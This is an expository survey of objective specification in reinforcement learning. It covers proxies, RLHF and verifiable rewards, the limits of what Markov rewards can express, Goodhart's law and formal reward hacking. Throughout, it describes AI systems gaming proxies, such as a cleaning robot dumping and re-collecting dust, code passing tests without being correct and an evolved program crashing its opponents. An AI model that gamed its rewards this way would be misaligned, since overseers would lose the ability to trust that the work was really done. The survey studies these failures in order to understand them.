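# Objective specification in AI and the limits of human-set reward functions

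## What an objective is and how a learning system gets one

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a résumé-screening program that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. The program rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but the training rewarded resemblance to earlier hires, so the program gave high ratings to résumés like theirs. It gave lower ratings to résumés with wording such as "women's chess club captain".

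In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that a learning or search process works to increase or decrease. A person picks the objective, and an algorithm makes many small changes to the numbers inside a model, each in a direction that improves the score. The algorithm finds the finished behaviour this way, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes out the steps. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, says that designers define the objective, collect the data and build the algorithm that guides the learning.

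The intended aim is what the designers want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. Usually nobody can state it in a form that a computer can evaluate, so designers use a proxy, a computable objective that stands in for the intended aim. Likeness to past hires was a proxy for quality. Plenty of proxies work well. Rudner and Toner point out that "predict which word comes next" turned out to be a powerful, if imperfect, proxy for "give a sensible response to any text prompt", and that in many of the fields where machine learning has advanced most, a good enough proxy was easy to find.

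### Rewards, returns and policies

Most of the vocabulary for discussing objectives comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent makes decisions in an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

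Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* teaches with a small grid that has all of these parts. The state is the agent's cell, an action is a move to a neighbouring cell, and the agent loses 1 point for every move until it reaches the goal cell. The same terms apply to a chatbot. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the language model as both agent and policy, and its actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words it produces one after another.

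Training does not aim at the largest reward on the next step. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a delivery robot takes two steps that cost 1 point each and a third step that delivers a parcel and earns 10, and suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. The return from the start is

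$$G_0 = -1 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2$$

The return would be 8 with $\gamma = 1$ and −1 with $\gamma = 0$. In the second case, the parcel would have no influence on the robot's first step. Murphy leaves the choice of discount factor to the designer, along with the reward function. In his example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and only this small difference favours the quicker route.

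The value of a state under a policy is the agent's return from that state onwards, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. If the robot's third step delivers the parcel only half the time and otherwise earns nothing, the starting value falls from 6.2 to 2.15. An optimal policy is one that no other policy exceeds in value, and reinforcement learning searches for policies with higher values.

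A reward function ranks whole courses of behaviour by their returns, and people can disagree with the ranking even when each single reward looks sensible. Knox compares two cars. One earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress, then crashes and loses 1, for a total of 3. The other stays parked and earns 0. Knox and colleagues could run this comparison on nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. A drive that arrives safely may earn more than either, so crashing is not necessarily the best policy under those rewards. The ranking becomes a problem when a safe arrival is impossible or uncertain, because the learner then has to trade one outcome against another.

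### Losses and fitness

Supervised learning and evolutionary search have their own terms for the objective. In supervised learning, the system sees examples with the right answers, and a loss measures how far its outputs are from those answers. If a language model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the word that actually comes next, the usual loss is $-\ln 0.25$, or about 1.39; at a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Rudner and Toner treat "loss function", "cost function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms, except that training raises a reward and lowers a loss or cost.

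Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a fitness function, and makes altered copies of those that score well. In Knox's table of terms across fields, fitness corresponds to return, and evolutionary search has no counterpart to the reward for a single step, because fitness grades a whole performance at once. Like any other score, fitness can lead to surprising results. One evolved tic-tac-toe program won games with moves that crashed its opponent's software.

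In supervised learning, each example comes with the correct answer, so the loss is computed from what the system should have done. A reward or fitness score, by contrast, only rates what the agent or candidate did. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search therefore have to find better behaviour by trial before it can be scored.

### Four meanings of "what the system is for"

A system's "goal" can mean any of four things. Rudner and Toner use the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The intended aim is to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything, including the mug. The objective as written might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and takes off points for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place.

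The behaviour that would maximise the formula depends on the formula and the robot's surroundings, regardless of what anyone hoped for. Under the formula just described, a robot that slammed the mug onto the right spot and cracked it would gain some points for speed and lose none for the crack, since the formula has no term for damage to the mug.

The trained system may pursue something different again, because training is a limited search through limited experience and may not find the behaviour that maximises reward. If the right spot was at the left end of the table in every training run, the robot may have learned to carry mugs to the left end, and it may keep doing so after someone moves the target. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Here, a system "pursues" the outcome that its actions tend to bring about, in new situations as well as familiar ones; the word implies nothing about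 an inner life.

Rudner and Toner call the intended aim the ideal specification and the written objective the design specification. They use a single term for the rest, the revealed specification, which is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use. That is enough for a policy audience, but an engineer whose robot has cracked a mug also needs to know the cause. If the robot breaks mugs because the formula omits damage, someone should change the formula. If the formula is right and the robot still heads for the left end of the table, a new formula won't help, and more varied training is the likelier remedy. The Amazon tool's fault was in its written objective, since by Rudner and Toner's account it learned what its designers had set it to learn.

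### How people set a reward

Many researchers never have to specify a reward function because, as Roy observes, most papers report results on established benchmarks that already include one. Roy notes that people building real applications do have to specify one, and that their choice can determine whether the project succeeds. A reward function is human-set when people choose its content, which they currently do by writing a formula, judging outputs, or picking the tests.

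A designer can specify an objective by writing a formula that assigns a number to each event that matters. Knox reproduces a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection with a blocked view: −0.01 for every step, −10 for a collision, and +1 for reaching the far side. Ignoring the small time penalty, one collision cancels out ten successful crossings, so the formula sets a policy on acceptable risk, whether or not anyone intended it to. Small changes to a formula can also change which behaviour is best. In Knox's grid, a reward of −1 per move makes the total reward depend only on the number of moves to the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. A seemingly equivalent reward of +1 for each move towards the goal, and 0 for other moves, lets an agent collect unlimited reward without discounting by stepping back and forth and never reaching the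 goal.

**Training a reward model.** Some results are easier to recognise than to define. In an experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. Several hundred such choices were enough to teach the robot the move. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Designers first train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output, to score the preferred output in each pair higher. They then use the network's score as the reward for reinforcement learning. For a language model, the outputs are answers. The reward is an estimate, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this estimation as recovering a hidden quantity from noisy preferences. The estimate can be wrong because people's choices may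 differ from what they would want on reflection, or because the network may mispredict those choices.

**Automatic checks.** For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, even if nobody could demonstrate how to reach it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with such checks, describes the approach as checking the final answer and ignoring the steps that led to it. Researchers call the resulting reward a verifiable reward. *CPMobius* (2026), which credits the framework to Lambert and colleagues (2024), defines it as 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as examples mathematics, unit tests for code, proof checking, factual questions that can be looked up in a database, and games that end in a win or a loss. It says the main advantage is that there is no reward model that could be wrong, and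 that one failure remains, which is that an answer can pass the check without being correct.

That remaining failure covers many cases. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that passing the public tests is necessary for code to be correct but not sufficient, so a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. For software agents that operate a computer, the checker itself has to be built. *UI-Mate* (2026) generates tasks automatically and requires each task's checker to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference solution. A separate stage then tests whether the checker captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference. A checker can meet the formal requirement and still test the wrong thing, so it can have the same problem as the written formula.

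Judged and checked rewards also overlap. Where no exact check exists, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a language model as the verifier. The model can give the whole answer a single yes or no, or it can use a checklist, so that an answer that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3. Such a reward has the form of a test but depends on a network's judgement. The statistical survey treats RLHF and exact checks as complementary because checks usually cover a narrow part of quality and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style.

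### Two questions about any objective

However people set an objective, they can ask whether a high score on it means they got what they wanted, and whether learning guided by it will produce a worthwhile result.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the former question early and clearly. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) imagines a learning machine that prepares for push-button war by playing war games, since nobody could give it enough experience of real war. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also describes a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine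 they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

That argument depends heavily on the clause about interruption. A poor objective is a nuisance when people notice the results and can still act, as Amazon's engineers did after several months. It becomes dangerous as the machine gets faster, its actions harder to undo, or its faults slower to show. Rudner and Toner worry most about the slow faults, which go undetected in every test before release and appear only at large scale or after a long time.

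Wiener's warning supposes a machine that succeeds at its task, but even an objective that is exactly right can give a system too little feedback to learn from. Murphy describes problems with sparse reward, where nearly every state and action earns zero and the agent gets feedback only when it happens to reach the goal. A proof checker gives sparse reward on a hard theorem because it returns 1 for a complete proof and 0 for everything else. A system that never completes a proof gets only zeros, which don't show which failed attempt contained a useful idea. People can add rewards for partial progress, but they then have to decide in advance what counts as progress, and for an unsolved problem they may not know. They also choose which problems the system works on, and they may overlook one that would have led to a more far-reaching result.

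## What a single reward number can express

A hand-written formula, a reward model and a proof checker all give an agent its reward as one number at a time. Before asking whether people have chosen the right numbers, one can ask whether right numbers exist for everything people might want. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004, proposes that they do. It holds that we can understand any goal or purpose as the aim of making total reward over time as large as possible on average. Each reward is a scalar, which means a single number rather than a list.

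If the hypothesis is true, an engineer whose agent misbehaves can always look for a better reward function, but if it is false, no better one exists for some aims.

### The conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) formalizes Sutton's reward hypothesis by replacing goals with preferences. A history is the sequence of an agent's observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences compare gambles over histories, such as a taxi ride that is quick nine times in ten and slow otherwise. The hypothesis holds for a set of preferences if some reward function, with some discounting, ranks every pair of policies as the preferences do. The paper proves that a reward function of the usual kind exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s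 theory of rational choice.

Completeness means that, for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out having no view. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy is not indifferent between them, so a single scale would misrepresent that person's aims. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, such as preferring a safe car to a fast one, the fast one to a cheap one, and the cheap one to the safe one.

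Independence is less obvious. It requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. This rules out caps on averages. Suppose a courier firm allows an average of one damaged parcel a day. Its careful method earns 5 a day and damages one parcel, while its hasty method earns 10 but damages two, which breaks the cap, so the firm prefers the careful method. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides each day whether the firm opens. The hasty method then damages an average of one parcel a day, which is within the cap, and earns an average of 5, while the careful method earns 2.5. The firm now prefers the hasty method, although the only change was to mix both methods with the same third option, closing. Bowling and colleagues construct such a reversal for constrained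 Markov decision processes, a standard way to pose a learning problem with a limit on some quantity other than reward.

Continuity means that, given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, there must be some odds at which a gamble between the good and the bad is worth exactly as much as getting the middling one for certain. No such odds exist for a designer who would refuse any chance of a death, however small, no matter how much speed it gained.

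Preferences that meet these four conditions have a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each history so that the average of $u$ ranks the gambles correctly. The reward at each step can then be defined as the change in $u$. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it may require remembering all of it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

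The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. Take two histories $A$ and $B$ and put the same step $t$ in front of both. In terms of utility, the condition is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr]$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, and the same for every pair of histories. An early step may weaken a preference about what follows, but may not reverse it. A diner who wants fish after soup and soup after fish breaks the condition. So does anyone whose preferences grow stronger with delay. When all five conditions hold, utility takes the form $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, which is the familiar return with a discount that can vary from step to step.

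The preferences fix the rewards only up to a positive multiple, so doubling every reward changes no ranking. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the limits of Markov rewards and asks what a reward of "7" means. The number has meaning only in comparison with the other rewards in the same function.

One objection is that people often break these conditions, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal can be coherent even when their behaviour is not. The theorem can then still apply, but the designer has to work out the coherent version of a muddled preference.

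### A task that no Markov reward expresses

The time condition is the one that ordinary tasks can break unnoticed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions in which the agent should take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state gives the version below, in which the agent should take the same action in both.

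A hypothetical shuttle train runs between two stations, North and South, and an automatic announcer speaks English or French at each arrival. The operator doesn't mind which language it speaks but wants the same one at both stations. The announcements don't affect where the train goes. Each policy is named by the language spoken at North, then the language spoken at South, so EF means English at North and French at South. EE and FF are good policies, and EF and FE are bad ones.

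Let $n_N$ and $n_S$ be the numbers of arrivals at North and South, discounted in the same way as rewards. They are the same for every policy because the train runs regardless. The returns are

$$G_{EE} = n_N\,r(N,E) + n_S\,r(S,E) \qquad G_{FF} = n_N\,r(N,F) + n_S\,r(S,F)$$

$$G_{EF} = n_N\,r(N,E) + n_S\,r(S,F) \qquad G_{FE} = n_N\,r(N,F) + n_S\,r(S,E)$$

Adding the two good returns uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding the two bad ones. Therefore

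$$G_{EE} + G_{FF} = G_{EF} + G_{FE}$$

For both good policies to beat both bad ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right, which no choice of rewards can achieve. For instance, rewarding English at both stations ranks EE first but FF last, below the two policies the operator wanted to avoid.

The example breaks the time condition because the better announcement at South depends on what the announcer has just said at North. Abel and colleagues show that the reward still cannot express the task, however the train moves between stations and whatever the discount factor. They rely on the fact that any policy short of the best has at least one state where a change of action would improve it. If FF were best and EE second, some single change to EE would have to improve it, but every such change gives a mixed policy, which is supposed to rank below EE. If EE and FF tied for best,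 either language would be optimal at either station, so the mixed policies would tie with them. For a similar reason, a reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where there are four good policies instead of two.

We can fix this problem by including the language of the last announcement in the state. The reward is then 1 whenever a new announcement matches the last one and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, EE and FF each have a return of $0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 9$, and EF and FE have a return of 0. The sums no longer have to be equal, because each announcement now changes the language stored in the state, and different policies visit different states.

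Remembering one word was enough here, but other aims may depend on much more of the past. Twenty choices between two actions produce over a million possible sequences. Abel and colleagues set aside history-based rewards partly because longer histories make learning from them so hard.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tested whether such failures occur only in puzzles, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Almost every setting contained some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor stand-in for what people want, so the result doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in real tasks, but it does suggest that the announcer example is not a rare exception.

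### Several aims, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study aims that engineers are more likely to encounter. They count a reward as expressing an aim only if it ranks all policies in the right order. A weaker test would require only that the right policy rank highest. Any fixed rule for choosing one action in each state would pass that test, since the reward could be 1 for following the rule and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate reject the weaker test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the learner depends on the ranking of the mediocre ones. This is a good reason, but a reward can fail their test by misranking two policies that training would never produce.

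Skalse and Abate prove that, for an agent with several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce the wanted ordering of policies only if that ordering comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose a kitchen robot is scored on speed and on care. One policy scores 10 on speed and 0 on care, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 5 and 5. A designer who judges a policy by its worse score prefers the third. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, its total is $5w_1 + 5w_2$, which is halfway between the totals of the other two, so it can never exceed both. Skalse and Abate reach the same negative result, apart from degenerate cases, for strict priorities, for counting how many targets a policy meets, and for maximising one score subject to a floor on another. Some of these aims can't be expressed even by a reward that depends on the whole history, because a strict priority or a floor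 on an average can violate continuity or independence, which such a reward still requires.

Skalse and Abate show that a single reward function can't always express aversion to risk. They compare a policy that reliably returns 5 with one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists would model a cautious person by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to each return before averaging, which gives about 2.24 for the sure 5 and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that no second reward function has a return equal to the square root of the first one's. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable courses of events alike, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant.

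If the objective is the square root of the total collected, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent already has. A Markov reward cannot depend on that amount unless the state includes it. With a running total in the state and no discounting, the designer can set each step's reward to the increase in the total's square root, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. In some environments an ordinary reward can produce the desired behaviour without the running total, but that reward would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

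Skalse and Abate also consider modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ordering, because the designer can identify and penalise every state from which the agent cannot return. No ordinary reward gives the right ordering in all environments, unless the task is not really modal. For example, penalising a cleaning robot for entering one cupboard whose door locks from outside would not help in another building. Such tasks matter for safety because much of the work on preventing side effects tries to keep an agent from closing off options.

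Engineers can still train agents for many of these aims, using existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and certain modal tasks. These algorithms have to optimise something other than the expected sum of a single Markov reward.

### Other ways to state an objective

A list of rewards can express more than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises it, though the paper gives no algorithm for checking its conditions.

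*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) makes the widest comparison, ordering 17 ways of specifying an objective. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. None of the 17 is both the most expressive and practical. Linear temporal logic scores a policy by the probability that a logical formula comes out true. It can specify the announcer example with the formula "always English or always French". But a formula is either true or false of a given run, so it cannot grade five runs from best to worst, as an ordinary reward can. Reward machines use a small internal memory to select which reward applies. Subramani and colleagues prove that linear temporal logic, reward machines, long-run average reward, regularised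 reinforcement learning and nonlinear functions of expected return can each express a task that the other four cannot.

The formalisms at the top of the ordering can express everything the ones below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. They also consider it generally intractable to optimise an arbitrary score assigned to each complete course of events. Their comparison covers only policies that ignore the past and environments with finitely many states, so it understates what an engineer can do by redesigning the state, as with the announcer's memory.

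Some researchers now question the reward hypothesis as a foundation for the field. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it as a dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and proposes replacing the reward function with goals, constraints and a model of the world. It argues that reward maximisation destroys interpretability, and that nobody knows how to break down a value function well enough to solve a game on the scale of *Zelda* when rewards are sparse. The *Zelda* argument is about solving a problem that has already been stated, since a reward could perfectly express the aim of finishing the game and still be a poor signal to learn from.

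### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that rewards can express all goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim, as it notes in a footnote. It argues that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, and that an agent pursuing even a simple reward in a rich enough environment would acquire most or all of those abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes this claim on several grounds.

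Silver and colleagues start from the premise that complicated surroundings force an agent to become capable. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which researchers had previously treated as separate problems. Vamplew and colleagues accept the premise for knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic use of language. They dispute it for social intelligence and for language in its full human form, where a speaker may want to persuade someone and also keep that person's trust. This objection looks weak, because an agent with a single long-run reward also has reason to keep people's trust if losing it would reduce later reward. However,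 AlphaZero shows that one reward was enough in board games, and extending that result to the natural world is a conjecture.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case about what a scalar can represent. Silver and colleagues write that one reward can stand for weighted combinations of objectives, but weighted sums miss some trade-offs, as the kitchen robot showed, and no scalar can represent strict priorities. Silver and colleagues also write that a scalar can represent risk-averse utilities. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate, despite appearing to contradict them, because the environment in Silver and colleagues' set-up issues the reward and can base it on the whole history, so the reward need not be Markov. Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis requires only that pursuing some rewards would produce intelligence, not that every goal has a reward, so no theorem about inexpressible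 tasks affects it.

The two sides also disagree about whether single-reward or multi-objective learning is the more general problem. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is a list of length one, so methods for lists also work for single rewards, but not the reverse. This is true by definition, but a list of rewards doesn't rank any policies until someone supplies a rule for combining them. Vamplew and colleagues also favor keeping the list because an agent can then learn about each reward separately and adapt quickly when priorities change.

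Vamplew and colleagues distinguish evolution, which selects for reproductive success, from the individual animal, which must balance hunger, thirst, pain and other drives. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can go hungry for days, so they doubt that one signal could carry both. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticises the reward hypothesis but accepts that having many drives does not refute it. A fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and the state can include whatever changes their weights, such as how long ago the animal ate. The paper's objection is that a drive sets a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Vamplew and colleagues, for their part, accept that evolution shows a process with one objective can produce creatures with many internal rewards, and that a scalar-reward agent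 might conceivably develop some too. They think it more practical to build them in.

Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument does not depend on whether Silver and colleagues are right about how general intelligence arises. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues liken this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues suggest that the path to general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. If so, a poorly chosen reward would produce an agent just as capable as a well-chosen one, and the choice would mainly affect what the agent does with its abilities. Vamplew and colleagues note that Silver and colleagues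 offer no guidance on which reward would suit people.

### From existence to a reward someone can write

Even where a theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, someone still has to find it. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that builds a reward from preferences that meet all five conditions. But the owner of their imagined airport taxi would still have to know, among other things, how much risk of injury and how much energy a faster trip is worth.

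Abel and colleagues give algorithms that either return a suitable reward or report that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the input. One version requires a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. With three actions and only twenty states, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, and a designer who could pick out the acceptable ones would have little need for a learning agent. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will end up may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward, even with clear preferences.

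Most designers instead guess at numbers. Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to assign a meaningful penalty to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Vamplew and colleagues think people would find it easier to write a separate reward for each concern than a single number for all of them. Writing the separate rewards probably would be easier, but people would still have to decide how much a scuffed wall matters compared with a dropped fork. Vamplew and colleagues also observe that describing a squirrel as maximising its survival does not bring us any closer to a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

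## When a proxy parts from what is wanted

Designers who cannot write down the reward they want usually train on one that seems close, and this often works for a while. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates Goodhart's law with exam marks, which usually reflect what students know. Students under enough pressure to score well may cheat, and their marks then rise without their learning anything. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern.

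David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, and exams can illustrate all of them. The student with the top mark was probably lucky as well as able. A link between marks and knowledge that holds for most students may fail at the extremes. Handing out the answers raises marks without increasing knowledge. Students who want the mark for its own sake will look for ways to game the exam.

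### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Neither wording of the law is precise enough to show which proxies are safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the question precise by writing the intended aim as a second reward function, the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers the return on the other. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the two expected returns, the pair is hackable over a set of policies when the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

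$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. The definition permits ties, so one return may change while the other stays the same.

Take a cleaning robot that earns 10 points for each load of dust it collects, and whose owner wants clean floors.

| Policy | Return on the proxy | Return on the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Clean once, properly | 10 | 10 |
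| Clean once, carelessly | 10 | 8 |
| Dump the dust and collect it again, repeatedly | 40 | −5 |

The pair is unhackable on the first three policies. Switching from idling to either kind of cleaning raises both returns, and switching from proper to careless cleaning lowers the return on the aim but leaves the return on the proxy at 10. Adding dumping as an option makes the pair hackable, because switching to it from any other policy raises the return on the proxy and lowers the return on the aim. The reward function has not changed, so a proxy that has worked well can fail when an agent becomes able to do something new.

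Even without dumping, the pair is unhackable only if the robot has to pick one policy and stick to it. Suppose it can clean properly nine days in ten and idle on the tenth, which averages 9 on both the proxy and the aim. Switching to careless cleaning every day raises the proxy average to 10 but lowers the aim average to 8, so the pair is hackable again.

### Why nearly all pairs are hackable

Mixtures cause this trouble in general because returns are linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times that the agent takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward and adding up gives the return:

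$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count. Ignoring discounting, a robot that collects four loads of dust earns 40, and one that collects half a load on average earns 5.

Now suppose the proxy gives 1 point each time the robot cleans the attic, while the owner values each cleaning of the attic or the kitchen at 1. If the robot cleans the attic one more time and the kitchen two fewer times, its proxy return rises by 1 and the value to the owner falls by 1. A similar exchange exists for any two reward functions that weigh the visit counts in different proportions, leaving aside differences that no policy can affect. Whether the robot can make the exchange depends on its set of policies. It can if the set includes every policy made by slightly adjusting the action probabilities of some policy, because Skalse and colleagues prove that such adjustments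 can move the visit counts in every direction the environment permits.

By their impossibility theorem, two reward functions are unhackable over any set of policies that contains such a neighbourhood only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions. It still applies if we consider only well-trained agents, because the set of policies within a small margin of the best proxy return also contains such a neighbourhood. So does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

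A useful proxy can be unhackable on a finite list of policies, because such a list contains no neighbourhood. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any finite list in which at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects an oversight by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With that condition, every reward function has a partner that is unhackable with it, ranks the policies differently and does not rate them all equal. To find a partner, one can gradually turn the reward function into its opposite. Before any two policies swap places in the ranking, their returns must become equal, and the reward function at the first tie is a suitable partner. The dust proxy has a tie of this kind between proper and careless cleaning.

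If the counts do lie on a line, the policies can only tie all at once. For example, a robot might choose only how many of its ten hours to spend cleaning and idle for the rest. Any reward function favors more cleaning, favors less, or ranks all the robot's policies equally, so no proxy can agree with the aim only in part.

Skalse and colleagues also show that a designer can safely leave out only a little. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but one that also ignores the bedroom is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Roughly, the omitted details together must not outweigh any single detail the proxy includes. To apply this rule, a designer has to know which details the proxy omits and how much those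 details matter.

### Narrow tasks and broad values

People usually reward an agent for a narrow task, such as cleaning, and hope that it will respect everything else they care about. Skalse and colleagues treat the narrow reward as a proxy for a reward that encodes those broad values. Since the two rewards rank policies differently, the theorem implies that the pair is hackable. The researchers infer that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. They think encoding those values may be intractable, so alternatives to maximising reward may be more promising. They recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

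The definition counts every disagreement between the proxy and the aim, which weakens this inference. It is symmetric, so a policy that does badly on the proxy but very well on the aim also makes the pair hackable. A dishwashing robot that neglected the dishes but solved climate change would be an example, though Skalse and colleagues think a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do this. The definition also ignores size, so a disagreement of a millionth of a point counts as much as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and suggest counting only large disagreements, or weighting them by how likely they are to come up in training. The theorem rules out a guarantee that narrow rewards are safe, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction that they will cause harm.

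Guarantees are possible if small errors are tolerated. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than 0.1 on any step, and $\gamma = 0.99$, their returns differ by at most $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. A policy with a higher proxy return than another can therefore have a true return at most 20 lower. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a bound for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the agent's model of how the world responds to its actions is slightly wrong. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simplified version of the bound allows the agent to misrank policies whose true returns differ by up to 100 times the model's error at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that plans further ahead therefore needs a much more accurate model for the same guarantee.

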